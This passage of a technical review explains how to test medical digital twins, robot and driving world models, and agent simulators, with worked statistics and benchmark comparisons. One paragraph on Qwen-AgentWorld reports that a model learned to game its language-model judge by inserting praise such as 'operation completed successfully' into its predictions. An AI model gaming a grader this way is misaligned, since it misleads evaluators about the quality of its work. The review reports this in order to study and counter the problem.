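|---|---|---|
| Blood chloride | 24 of 94 | Too low |
| Blood sodium | 21 of 94 | Too high |
| Blood potassium | 13 of 94 | In one consistent direction |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | Too low |

Tests using Manski's original bounds rejected only 22 of 690 hypotheses, or 3% compared with 6%. Replacing the exact margins with approximate ones from resampling the data raised rejections under the new bounds from 85 to 281. The exact test therefore probably misses many errors that the data could reveal.

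These results give Pulse's developers specific errors to investigate, but they don't identify the cause. All but two of the 85 rejections involved measurements that Pulse starts at default values because users can't enter the patient's actual values. Some of the error may therefore have been present before any simulated treatment.

None of the 334 hypotheses about heart rate and breathing rate failed. Pulse may simulate both rates well, or its errors may have gone undetected because the bounds were too wide or there were too few records.

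The bounds are especially wide for rare treatments. Doctors gave no vasopressor in 86% of the recorded patient-hours. Of the 20 dose combinations that include a vasopressor, 17 each account for less than 1% of all recorded patient-hours. Unless such a dose is common in some identifiable group, the bounds cover nearly the whole possible range. The test is therefore weakest for treatments that doctors rarely try, which are the ones a hospital might most want to use a simulator to learn about.

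The test also assumes that conditions stay the same. If a hospital admits different patients or changes a part of care that the simulator leaves out, a prediction that was wrong in the old records may be right for new patients, or the reverse.

### Why a close match can mislead

A simpler test would compare the twin's output directly with the outcomes of people who received the same actions. Cornish and colleagues illustrate the problem with this comparison using a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on old ones, so the hard braking in the log comes mostly from cars with new pads. The log doesn't record the age of the pads.

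Suppose 60% of the cars have new pads, and only their drivers brake hard. In the log, hard braking worked every time. A twin that predicts 100% success matches the log, while a correct twin predicts 60% for the whole fleet and appears badly wrong. Both predictions fall within the worst-case bounds of 60% to 100%, so the bounds refute neither twin, but they don't favour the wrong one either.

The same thing can happen with real data. Cornish and colleagues compared Pulse's blood bicarbonate output with the records of two groups of patients, each on a different sequence of treatments. The simulated and recorded averages were closer in one group, yet the test refuted Pulse's output for that group in the first hour and did not refute its output for the other group at any hour.

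Whether a gap between a prediction and the observed survival rate refutes the prediction depends on the width of the bounds. If 98% of patients received a treatment and 70% of those survived, the bounds on survival if everyone were treated run from 68.6% to 70.6%, so a prediction of 73% is wrong. If only 30% received it, with the same survival rate, the bounds run from 21% to 91%, and a prediction of 85% could be right. It could also be wrong by much more than the 73% prediction was, so the failure to refute it doesn't show that it is more accurate.

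### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Worst-case bounds allow for any confounder, however implausible. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers instead calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn a result, then judge whether one that strong is likely to exist.

*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (Díaz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example. In 1959, some scientists still argued that a hidden factor, such as a genetic trait, might cause both smoking and lung cancer. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues calculated that, to explain the link, such a factor would have to make people nine times as likely to smoke. Researchers looked for one, but every candidate was much too weak.

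The same analysis can also show that a result is fragile. Several observational studies found that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease, but later randomised trials found that it increased the risk. Díaz and colleagues report that a hidden factor with an odds ratio of only 1.13 for receiving the therapy could have explained the apparent benefit, though they add that some controversy about the therapy remains.

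Analysts often summarise this strength with an E-value, the measure Rhee used in the stroke study. For a risk ratio RR above 1, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula as

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the survival example, untreated patients were 1.33 times as likely to survive as treated ones (80% compared with 60%), which gives an E-value of 2. A hidden factor with a risk ratio of 2 for both treatment and survival could therefore explain the whole difference. Severity is an obvious candidate, so the hospital shouldn't conclude that the treatment is harmful. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers name possible confounders and compare the E-value with the strength of factors they did measure. Readers need that comparison to judge whether an E-value of 2 is high or low.

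Sensitivity analysis can also use outside knowledge instead of the worst case. Díaz and colleagues studied 55 patients who took the drug nifurtimox for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, but had lost track of 36 of them thirty years later. Tests no longer detected the infection in 16 of the other 19, which is 29% of all 55 patients even if the drug failed in everyone they lost track of. Other studies suggest that the infection becomes undetectable in at most 5% of untreated patients. After adjusting for recorded differences, Díaz and colleagues found that the evidence for a benefit would hold as long as the untreated rate was below 19%.

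For sequences of decisions, the allowance for confounding can grow with every step. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) avoids this by assuming that a hidden factor affects only one decision. In simulated sepsis care, its comparison of policies with and without antibiotics held for confounding strengths up to 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler bound. The simulated confounding had a strength of 5, so only the new bound was adequate. But the improvement depends on the hidden factor affecting only one decision, which records alone can't establish.

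### Outcomes that the action cannot affect

Another way to look for hidden confounding is to repeat the analysis where the true effect is known to be zero. This can be done with a negative control outcome, which the action can't affect but which shares the confounders of the outcome of interest.

Suppose pneumonia patients on drug A die less often than those on drug B, even after an analyst adjusts for everything in the records. She runs the same analysis on hip fractures over the following year. Neither drug should affect fractures, but frail patients are more likely both to break a hip and to die of pneumonia. If patients on drug A also have fewer fractures, doctors may have given it to less frail patients, which may partly explain the difference in deaths.

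Finding no difference in fractures would be weaker evidence. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, warn that there may be too few events to detect a bias, or that two biases may cancel out. The control may also miss a confounder. If doctors chose drugs according to the severity of each patient's lung damage, comparing hip fractures might not reveal this. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why they expected the control to share the biases of the main analysis.

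Testers can also simulate interventions that should have no effect. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) includes this test in its proposed checks for digital twins, which are simulations of patients. Under the proposal, a twin passes only if the test had enough power to detect an error of a size fixed in advance, and even then the pass is "not positive causal evidence". A twin that correctly predicts no effect from a dummy pill may still be wrong about the dose of a real drug.

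## Testing a world model against repeated runs, and how planning enlarges its errors

A hospital's records can show that a digital twin is wrong, but they contain little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely give. A tester can learn much more about a system that she can return to an earlier state, because she can try several actions from the same starting point and check a world model's prediction for each one. In chess, for example, she can play a move, see the reply, restore the position and try a different move.

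### The matched-reset test

The tester chooses a starting state and a list of actions, and the world model predicts what will follow from each action. She then carries out the actions one at a time, restoring the starting state before each one, and compares each prediction with what happened. *Kairos* (2026), a technical report on a world model for robots, proposes this test for choices such as whether to grasp or push an object, or whether to take a narrow passage or a detour.

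An invented result for a robot arm that has to move a cup, with 100 runs of each action, might look like this:

| Action | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp from the left | 80% | 78% |
| Grasp from the right | 75% | 52% |
| Push | 40% | 44% |
| Lift by the handle | 30% | 29% |

The model badly overrates grasping from the right. If an operator always grasped from the left, the log would contain only cases like those in the first row, and the model would be off by 2 percentage points on it.

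*Kairos* suggests several scores, including how often the model correctly predicts success or failure and how closely its ranking of the actions matches the real one. In the table, the ranking is perfect despite the 23-point error. *Kairos* does not carry out the test itself. It describes its existing benchmark results as proxy evidence and leaves closed-loop trials on real robots to future work.

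The test also depends on what the reset restores. If the tester puts back the arm and the cup but chance events can differ between runs, she is testing interventional predictions and has to repeat each action many times. She needs about 360 runs of each action for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 60%. If she can also replay the same chance events, such as the same gust of wind, she can test individual counterfactuals. Replaying them also makes the comparison of averages more precise. If the better action succeeds whenever the worse one does, and in a further 10% of all replays, she needs about a fifth as many runs.

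*CG-World* (2026), a dataset and protocol for world models, distinguishes these kinds of run and reserves the label "strict counterfactual" for runs that start from a fully recorded history and hold its outside influences fixed. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* explains why: a model can produce convincing videos of two actions and still fail as a counterfactual model, because hidden background factors may differ between the videos.

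### How closely a tester can repeat a situation

Games and simulators allow exact resets because a program can save its whole state, including its random number generator. Even then, a replay may be exact on only one machine. In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) replayed 2,000 simulated episodes and reproduced all 393 million stored pixel values. An earlier replay of the same actions on a Linux computer gave different data, although the summary results agreed.

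Software agents can work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system that a tester can delete and recreate. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes an agent that uses such resets to learn from failures. When a database query or a piece of code fails, a generator proposes up to four small edits, and the system runs the edited versions through a checker, such as a test suite, to learn what they would have done. Recreating the sandbox does not exactly restore the original conditions when a command depends on something outside it, such as a live website or another person's account.

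Resets on a robot bench are approximate. A technician can return a cup to within a millimetre of its mark, but the gripper's pads wear and the motors warm up, and *Kairos* notes that a small change in friction or grip can decide whether a task succeeds. The tester should also repeat the same action several times. If identical pushes leave the cup anywhere within a 2-centimetre range, it will take many runs to check a predicted half-centimetre difference between two kinds of push.

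Nobody can reset a patient, a battle or a road accident.

### Replaying a driving scene

Companies that build driving software want to use a recording from a real car to find out what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. Developers of driving world models, which generate video of what a car's camera would see, often claim their models can predict this. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Vista and DrivingWorld, in the CARLA driving simulator, where they could rerun the same scene.

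They built 186 cases from 72 starting set-ups in three simulated towns. In 60 cases a vehicle emerges from a side street, in 45 another vehicle cuts in, and in 81 the vehicle ahead brakes. They ran every case three times:

- In the factual run, the car follows its original path and the event happens.
- In the alternative run, the car speeds up to 1.6 times its recorded pace, slows to 0.4 times or stops, and the event happens exactly as before.
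- In the event-free run, the car makes the same change, but the other vehicle never starts its manoeuvre.

Each run lasts 2.5 seconds. The first 1.5 seconds are common to all three, and the models have to predict the last second.

The main score measures whether a predicted video looks more like the alternative run, P, or the event-free run, U. An image-recognition network compares the videos frame by frame and gives a similarity s. For any video V, let Δ(V) = s(V, P) − s(V, U). Then

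recovered fraction = (Δ(prediction) − Δ(U)) / (Δ(P) − Δ(U))

The recovered fraction is 1 when a prediction's Δ equals Δ(P) and 0 when it equals Δ(U). For example, if P and U have a similarity of 0.90, then Δ(P) is 0.10 and Δ(U) is −0.10. A prediction with a similarity of 0.85 to P and 0.89 to U has a Δ of −0.04, so its recovered fraction is (−0.04 + 0.10)/(0.10 + 0.10), or 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues first gave the models only the shared history and the new action, then added evidence from the factual run. Their program estimated the distance to everything in the recorded footage, turned the footage into coloured points in space, and worked out how those points would look from the car's new position. The world model filled in whatever the original camera had not seen. The table gives the recovered fraction, measured with two image networks, DINOv2 and CLIP. The last three rows come from a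 simpler version of the method, which they used to check where the improvement came from.

| What the prediction used | Vista | DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|
| History and new action only | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.24 |
| Recorded footage added, full method | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.64 |
| Recorded footage added, without the world model's repair of the gaps | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| Footage from the same moment | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.64 |
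| Footage from half a second earlier | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.47 |
| Footage from a different case | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.59 |

With only the history and the new action, the models produced fluent videos that often left out the other vehicle or put it in the wrong place. This is expected when a car emerges from a side street after the history ends, because the history contains no sign of it. The recorded footage supplied the missing information, and moving it to the new viewpoint produced nearly all of the gain. The world model's repairs mostly made the result look better, reducing its perceptual distance to the true video from 0.195 to 0.169 for Vista and from 0.238 to 0.211 for DrivingWorld.

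In the row for a different case, footage from another case with the same type of event scored almost as well as the right footage, so the recovered fraction mainly measures whether a similar event appears. Perceptual distance did reveal the substitution, rising from 0.225 to 0.564 for Vista, so readers need both numbers. The scores are also least reliable for braking vehicles, because the vehicle ahead looks larger whenever the camera car speeds up, whether or not that vehicle brakes.

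The experiment is good evidence that a model needs information about what happened in an episode to predict what would have happened under another action. This agrees with the simulator results in *Counterfactual World Models* and with the proofs about individual counterfactuals.

We can learn much less about planning from the experiment. A planner has to choose before the side-street car appears, when no footage of it exists. The low scores also don't show that the two models forecast badly. The event happens in all 186 factual runs, so if the history made it only 30% likely, a perfect forecaster would include it in about 30% of its videos and score roughly 0.3 on average. To test the forecasts, researchers would have to run the same history many times, count the runs with and without the event, and compare its frequency in those runs with its frequency in the models' videos.

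The other vehicles also followed scripts and couldn't react. Zhang and colleagues defend this for one second, about how long a driver takes to respond. Over a longer period, their method could show a pedestrian walking on when she would have stopped for the slower car. Both models also received images unlike those in their training data, which may have lowered their scores.

### Predicting the result of a command

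A language model can serve as a world model for a software agent by predicting the text that will come back when the agent runs a command, calls a tool or clicks on a screen. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, tests this ability on 2,170 samples from seven kinds of environment, such as command lines, web search and phone apps. The team ran agents in real environments and recorded the response to each action. The model being tested receives the history and the action and predicts the response. Another language model scores the prediction against the real response on five criteria, including format and factual accuracy. The text of a file has to match exactly, but a timestamp only has to be plausible.

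The team's larger model scored highest overall, with 58.71 out of 100 against 58.25 for GPT-5.4. This lead means little, because the team had trained its model with the same five-part marking scheme. The differences between environments are more informative. The best score was 70.10 for tool calls and 68.49 for software engineering, but only 37.82 for web search, where the right answer depends on pages that keep changing.

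During training, the team's model learned to get higher marks from a language-model judge by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". In response, the team gave this text no credit where an exact match was required, and used ordinary programs to mark part of the training data. Language-model judges do seem to agree about which models are better. Three from different companies ranked the candidates in nearly the same order, although they gave different marks.

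For planning, the main weakness is that the test scores only the action an agent took. The agents were strong, and strong agents rarely run a command that deletes the wrong folder. A model could therefore do well and still be poor at predicting the effects of the commands a planner most needs to reject. *R-WoM* (2025) instead showed language models the current screen and an action, and had them pick the true next screen from two candidates. They were right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the wrong candidate came from another moment in the same session, not from a different action on the same screen. In a sandbox, testers could easily compare different actions by restoring the same state before each command.

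A language model may also fail because its prompt leaves something out. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to fit faithfully into one prompt. A model that never sees a file can't reliably predict what a command will print from it. If a model predicts a page of output correctly but omits the one line saying that the disk is full, its average accuracy will still be high, but the agent may choose the wrong next step. *MemWM* (2026) therefore proposes a score for whether a predicted state preserves the facts that affect behaviour.

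### Whether a model responds to the action

A model can receive an action as an input and almost ignore it. Subramanian tested for this with a small model trained on a simulated soft object deformed by a force. He made two copies of the simulator's full state, applied the recorded command to one and a command from another episode to the other, and tracked the difference through each stage. The model predicts a compressed description of the next image, so he could compare how much changing the command should have altered that description with how much it altered the prediction.

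In 41.5% of 3,000 pairs, the two commands moved the object's particles differently but produced identical images, because the difference was typically under a thousandth of a pixel. A model scored on those images could not get credit for distinguishing the commands.

Subramanian then looked at the 579 pairs with the most visible differences. In two separately trained versions of the model, changing the command typically moved the prediction by only 0.5% and 2.2% of the change that should have occurred, measured in squared distance. The models did respond to the current state, since changing it by a matching amount moved the prediction 190 and 53 times as much as changing the command did.

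Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this problem. In four trained versions, giving the model the wrong command changed its error by at most 0.04%. Models trained with no command had a lower ten-step error in two of four comparisons. A tester who saw only those errors could conclude that the model was as good as any other, but a planner using it would get nearly the same predicted future for every option.

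The results come from one very small model in a two-dimensional world where friction-like damping quickly removed most effects of the commands. Larger models with stronger actions may behave differently. Subramanian also measured only the size of the response, not whether its direction was correct, and he didn't test planning. The method is still useful because anyone with a simulator that can copy its state can check whether changing the action changes the prediction by roughly the right amount.

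### How small errors add up

A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next. Any error in the first prediction carries into the second, which adds its own. In Subramanian's ten trained models, the average squared error was 13 to 23 times as large after ten steps as after one. Independent errors that accumulated would have made it 10 times as large, and equal errors in the same direction would have made it 100 times as large. For eight of the ten models, the error after ten steps was more than three times the error from always guessing the average.

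The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far such errors can distort the estimated value of a policy. Suppose a system earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, so that a reward one step later counts for 1% less. The highest possible value is then 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Suppose also that the model's rewards are correct but its probabilities for the next state are slightly wrong, with a total absolute error (L1 norm) ε of 0.01 at each step.

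The calculation has three steps:

1. An L1 error of 0.01 means that the model puts 0.5% of the probability on the wrong next states, because whatever it takes from one state it adds to another.
2. The best and worst next states can differ in value by at most 100. One step's error can therefore shift the estimate by at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 100, or 0.495.
3. The same error can occur at every later step. Adding up the discounted errors multiplies 0.495 by 100, which gives 49.5.

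In general, the limit is

value error ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

A model that is 99.5% right about each step can therefore be wrong by about half the scale. With a discount factor of 0.9, which puts most of the weight on roughly the next ten steps, the highest value is 10 and the limit on the error is 0.45, less than 5% of the scale.

The lemma gives a worst case, but ordinary systems can also produce large errors. A machine with a 0.5% chance of breaking at each step earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a model that leaves out breakdowns estimates the machine's value at 100, while the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67. In a single-step test, the model would still predict the next state correctly 99.5% of the time.

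Early errors fade in some systems, such as a room that a thermostat returns to a set temperature. A planner can also observe the real situation after each action and plan again, which stops errors from carrying over from one plan to the next. But each new plan still relies on the model for every step it looks ahead, and replanning can't undo damage an earlier action has caused.

### Why the chosen action looks better than it is

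A planner also tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates, even when the model's errors average out to zero. If ten actions are equally good, and the model estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the planner will pick the action with the largest error. On average, the estimate for that action is about 1.5 above its true value. With 100 actions, the excess is about 2.5.

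A search over sequences considers far more options. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 sequences, and the largest of 100,000 independent errors would average about 4.4 units. Sequences that share steps also share errors, so the real excess is usually smaller, but a more thorough search still tends to find more of the model's mistakes.

When all the actions are equally good, choosing the one with the highest estimate does no harm, though the result may fall short of the prediction. Harm occurs when the model is less certain about some actions than others. Suppose nine familiar actions each have a true value of 0, and the model's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 0.1. A tenth action, which rarely appears in the training data, has a true value of −1, and the model's error for it has a standard deviation of 2. This unfamiliar action will get the highest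 estimate about 28% of the time, always because the model has greatly overrated it, and the planner will then choose an action that is 1 unit worse than the others.

Poor coverage harms planning more than forecasting because a forecaster rarely has to predict unfamiliar situations, while a planner searches through unfamiliar actions and picks those the model overrates. The same effect probably inflated the learning algorithms' own estimates in Rhee's stroke study.

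A tester who can reset the system can measure the effect. She lets the planner choose an action, records the model's prediction, carries out the action many times and compares the average result with the prediction. A test on randomly chosen actions would miss the problem, because the model's errors on those actions may well average out to zero.

Developers can reduce the effect by making the planner subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate. In the example, subtracting one standard deviation cuts the chance of choosing the bad action from 28% to about 6%. But this only works if the model reliably indicates which of its estimates are uncertain, and it also makes the planner avoid unfamiliar actions that would have turned out well.

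### When a more accurate model chooses worse

Developers commonly train a world model to reduce its average prediction error, then use it to choose actions that earn a high reward. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns a world model and plans with it, call the gap between these aims objective mismatch.

A model with smaller prediction errors can still lead to the worse choice, even with only two actions. Suppose a grasp succeeds 70% of the time and a push 60%. Model 1 predicts 64% for the grasp and 65% for the push, so its errors are 6 and 5 percentage points, but a planner using it would choose the push. Model 2 predicts 50% and 40%, so its errors are 20 points each, but a planner using it would correctly choose the grasp. Model 1 would score better on any standard accuracy measure.

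Subramanian found a related problem in comparing errors between models. One training method gave an average ten-step error 8.36 times lower than another. But the first method's internal descriptions varied mainly along about 4 of their 128 dimensions, and a description that varies little can be easier to predict, so the lower error was not evidence that the method predicted the physics better. The other method wasn't clearly better either, since one of its two versions used even fewer dimensions.

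*Qwen-AgentWorld* provides more practical evidence from training agents in environments simulated by language models. This is different from planning, but it also depends on the model being useful for choosing actions. In one experiment, a more accurate simulator led to better results. Training with the best simulator raised an agent's score on a benchmark of office-style tasks from 47.9 to 55.0. When the agent was instead trained with a simulator that had scored about eight points lower on the accuracy test, its score was almost unchanged, at 47.8.

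In another experiment, an agent's score on a test in real environments fell from 32.4 to 31.5 after it was trained to use software tools in the best simulator. The team then gave the simulator more information about the hidden state of each environment, and told it to inject errors and withhold some results to make the agent's tasks harder. The agent's score rose to 36.1. Because the team made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

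The results for search agents are harder to explain by the simulator's accuracy. The team trained one agent with a live search engine and another in invented worlds, where the simulator made up every fact and gave only partial answers. On a test that required real searches, the agent trained in invented worlds scored 50.3%, while the agent trained with the live engine scored 45.6%. The live engine was less useful for training even though it is, in effect, a perfect simulator of itself. Its summaries often contained the answer, so the agent learned to open fewer pages. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps with one base model, and the agent trained with the live engine might have caught up later.

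Accuracy still matters, because a model with no errors would rank every action correctly. But real models make some mistakes that change the choice and others that don't, and an average error combines the two.

### Getting the ranking right

An inaccurate model can still be good enough for planning, because the planner only has to identify the best action. Researchers have formalized this idea as value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for a given goal and set of policies, if it assigns each policy the same expected total reward as the environment does. Its other predictions can be wrong. MuZero, which predicts only the quantities needed for planning, has used this approach with great success in games.

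*Kairos* makes a similar argument about robots. A robot picking up a cup has to keep track of the cup's position and friction, but it can ignore the shape of the clouds outside the window. The report measures what a model's compressed description of the situation leaves out by the extra cost it causes:

regret = lowest expected cost using the compressed description − lowest expected cost using the full history

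If the regret is zero, the description has lost nothing the robot needs for that task. This is a better target than realistic video but harder to measure, because the tester has to know what the best possible planner would achieve in each case. *Kairos* defines this regret but doesn't measure it in real robots.

Ranking the options correctly is enough for a planner with one fixed goal, as the reply says, but not when a safety rule sets an absolute threshold. Suppose two manoeuvres have collision risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a model puts them at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The model ranks them correctly, but if the rule forbids any risk above 1 in 20,000, a planner using these estimates will allow both manoeuvres when it should rule out both.

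Value equivalence also depends on the goal. A delivery robot's model may leave out how much noise the robot makes on each route, and this won't matter until the owner asks for quiet deliveries at night. A system that has to serve more goals needs a model that gets more features of the world right.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a proof by Richens and colleagues (2025) that any agent able to generalise across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model, even if its developers never built one. This is consistent with value equivalence, because a very limited model can be enough for an agent with a single goal but not for one with many.

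We can see why from the agent's choices. A robot might have two ways to reach a goal, pushing a stiff door or taking a lottery with a 50% chance of success. If it chooses well, it will push the door if the door opens more than half the time. If we vary the lottery's odds and the robot keeps choosing well, the odds at which it switches reveal how likely the door is to open. Other goals would reveal other probabilities in the same way.

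The theorem implies that a capable general agent contains predictions a tester can examine, but it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. An agent can succeed at most tasks and still be badly wrong about a rare breakdown. If the situation can be reset, the tester can infer the agent's predictions from choices like the one between the door and the lottery, then push the door a few hundred times to check them.

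## Testing a decision system inside a simulator

Testers can't restore a busy junction to the same state and send a car through it repeatedly, so developers of automated cars rebuild the junction in software, usually from recordings of real drives. The conclusions they can draw from such a test depend on how the simulated road changes after the car makes its choice.

### Replaying a recorded drive

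In an open-loop test, the planner's choices don't affect what it sees next. The planner receives what a car's sensors recorded at one moment and plans a path for the next few seconds. The tester measures how far this plan lies from the path the human driver took, then moves on to the next recorded moment. The test takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

A planner scores well by imitating the recorded driver, which can take little understanding of the road. Suppose the driver brakes for a red light. A second later, the recording shows the car already slowing, so a planner that continues the current motion will stay close to the driver's path without detecting the light. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a driving benchmark of the same name, reports that "blind" planners, whose only input is the car's own past movement, have reached state-of-the-art scores because most recorded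 moments are this easy.

In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the plan, so the planner's next input depends on where it has steered. The planner also has to start braking by itself. If it has learned to brake only when the car is already braking, it will run a red light.

Closed-loop tests also show how steering errors accumulate. If each plan drifts 10 centimetres to the right in its first second, an open-loop test records an error of 10 centimetres, because the next recorded moment puts the car back on the driver's path. In a closed-loop test, the car is 1.5 metres off the path after 15 seconds, in a position the planner may never have encountered in training.

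Open-loop scores can also be too harsh. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that they often penalise valid alternatives. A driver can pass a parked van at several safe speeds, but only the recorded speed counts as correct.

### How far the two scores diverge

The nuPlan benchmark, which draws on 1,300 hours of real driving, let researchers compare open-loop and closed-loop tests directly. *NuPlan* (2021) sets out one open-loop test and two closed-loop tests. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in one closed-loop test and react to the car in the other. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a range of planners on all three tests, using 1,118 scenarios. The closed-loop scores reward progress, safe gaps and comfort, and a collision that is the car's fault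 usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (small learned network) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (fixed rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, with several plans tried out first) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
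| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a learned adjustment) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open uses the centerline of its lane and the car's own recent motion, but no information about other vehicles. It had the best open-loop score of any planner but did badly in both closed-loop tests. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules more than twenty years old, came last in the open-loop test but beat every purely learned planner in the closed-loop tests.

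The clearest example is PDM-Hybrid, which keeps PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and uses a network to adjust only the rest. The simulated car steers using only the first two seconds of each plan before it gets a new one. The adjustment therefore doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, without changing how the car drove.

The closed-loop scores also call for some caution. nuPlan's reacting vehicles follow IDM too, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. Any such advantage can't explain much of the result, because IDM did almost as well in replayed traffic. PDM-Closed has a different advantage because it chooses among its plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring method.

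### Cheaper tests that approximate a closed loop

Closed-loop simulation is slow, and its camera images often look artificial. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper tests that predict its results. NAVSIM takes one plan made from real sensor data, moves the car along it for four seconds while everyone else repeats the recording, and scores what happens:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

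NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. The other terms, also between 0 and 1, cover time to collision, progress and comfort. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and gets full marks on the other terms scores 11/12, or 92%, and one that drives into another vehicle scores zero. This score is a better measure than distance from the human's path. But the test never feeds the results of the plan back to the planner, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes it as open-loop.

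Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before any test, they generate camera images for each recorded scene from positions the car might plausibly have reached four seconds later, to either side of the human's path and further forward or back. A planner first plans from the real images, then from each of the generated positions. The positions nearest to where its first plan ended count most. The final score multiplies the scores from the two stages, so a planner has to drive well and also recover from being slightly out of place.

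"Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving" compares its method's scores with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test, so the method accounts for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores and the single-stage test for about 70%. The method needs about 13 plans per scene, while nuPlan needs 80.

This correlation is partly built in, since the vehicles in both tests follow IDM. It also doesn't test the generated images, because nuPlan gives planners the true positions of everything. Cao and colleagues tested the images separately, using a planner trained only on real ones. Replacing real images with generated ones from the same viewpoint lowered the planner's score only from 62.3 to 61.0, but moving the planner to the new positions lowered the score to 44.2. The planner mainly struggled to recover from positions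 the human driver had never been in.

The newest comparison, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in a different simulator, CARLA. Distance from the human's path again did not correlate significantly with the closed-loop score (−0.36 across seven planners), while NAVSIM's score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it across eight planners.

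With only eight planners, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, by the usual approximation. Some planners also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight, came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly, but this is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of Bench2Drive behind these scores reports slow driving separately.

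Bench2Drive is itself an imperfect standard. Its comfort limits come from earlier benchmarks, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that nobody had asked whether they still measure comfort in a closed loop. A car that stops and never moves again can score well on comfort because it isn't accelerating or turning.

### How other road users react

A simulator for testing a decision system has to predict how people will react to the system's actions. A pedestrian may walk differently in front of a car that brakes earlier than the recorded one did, so a recording may not show what she would have done. A simulator for testing a detector can leave out these reactions and replay the recording, because she walks the same way whether or not the software finds her.

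Replayed traffic does not react to the planner, so if the planner slows down where the human driver did not, the recorded vehicle behind drives into it. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which such artefacts caused the vast majority of failures in non-reactive closed-loop simulation.

Reacting traffic avoids this, but somebody has to write or train a model of the other drivers. IDM sets a vehicle's acceleration as

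acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

where v is its speed, v₀ the speed it would like, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the gap it tries to keep, and a and δ are constants. Take δ = 4 and a vehicle at half its preferred speed. With a gap of twice s*, it accelerates at 0.69a. With a gap of half s*, it brakes at about 3a. Every simulated driver follows this rule without ever looking at a phone, so a planner that cuts in sharply may seem safer than it is.

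The last row of the earlier table shows a related effect. The human driver's recorded path scores 94 when the other vehicles follow their own recorded paths, but only 80 when simulated vehicles react to it. The reacting vehicles end up in different places than the recorded ones did, so a path fixed in advance can run into them.

The robotaxi company Waymo runs a public competition to measure realism. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. An entrant's program continues each recorded scene many times, and the score estimates how probable the real behaviour was among the simulated versions (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026). For example, if a real driver slowed at 2 m/s² and about a quarter of his simulated versions slowed that hard, the recorded behaviour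 gets a probability of about a quarter.

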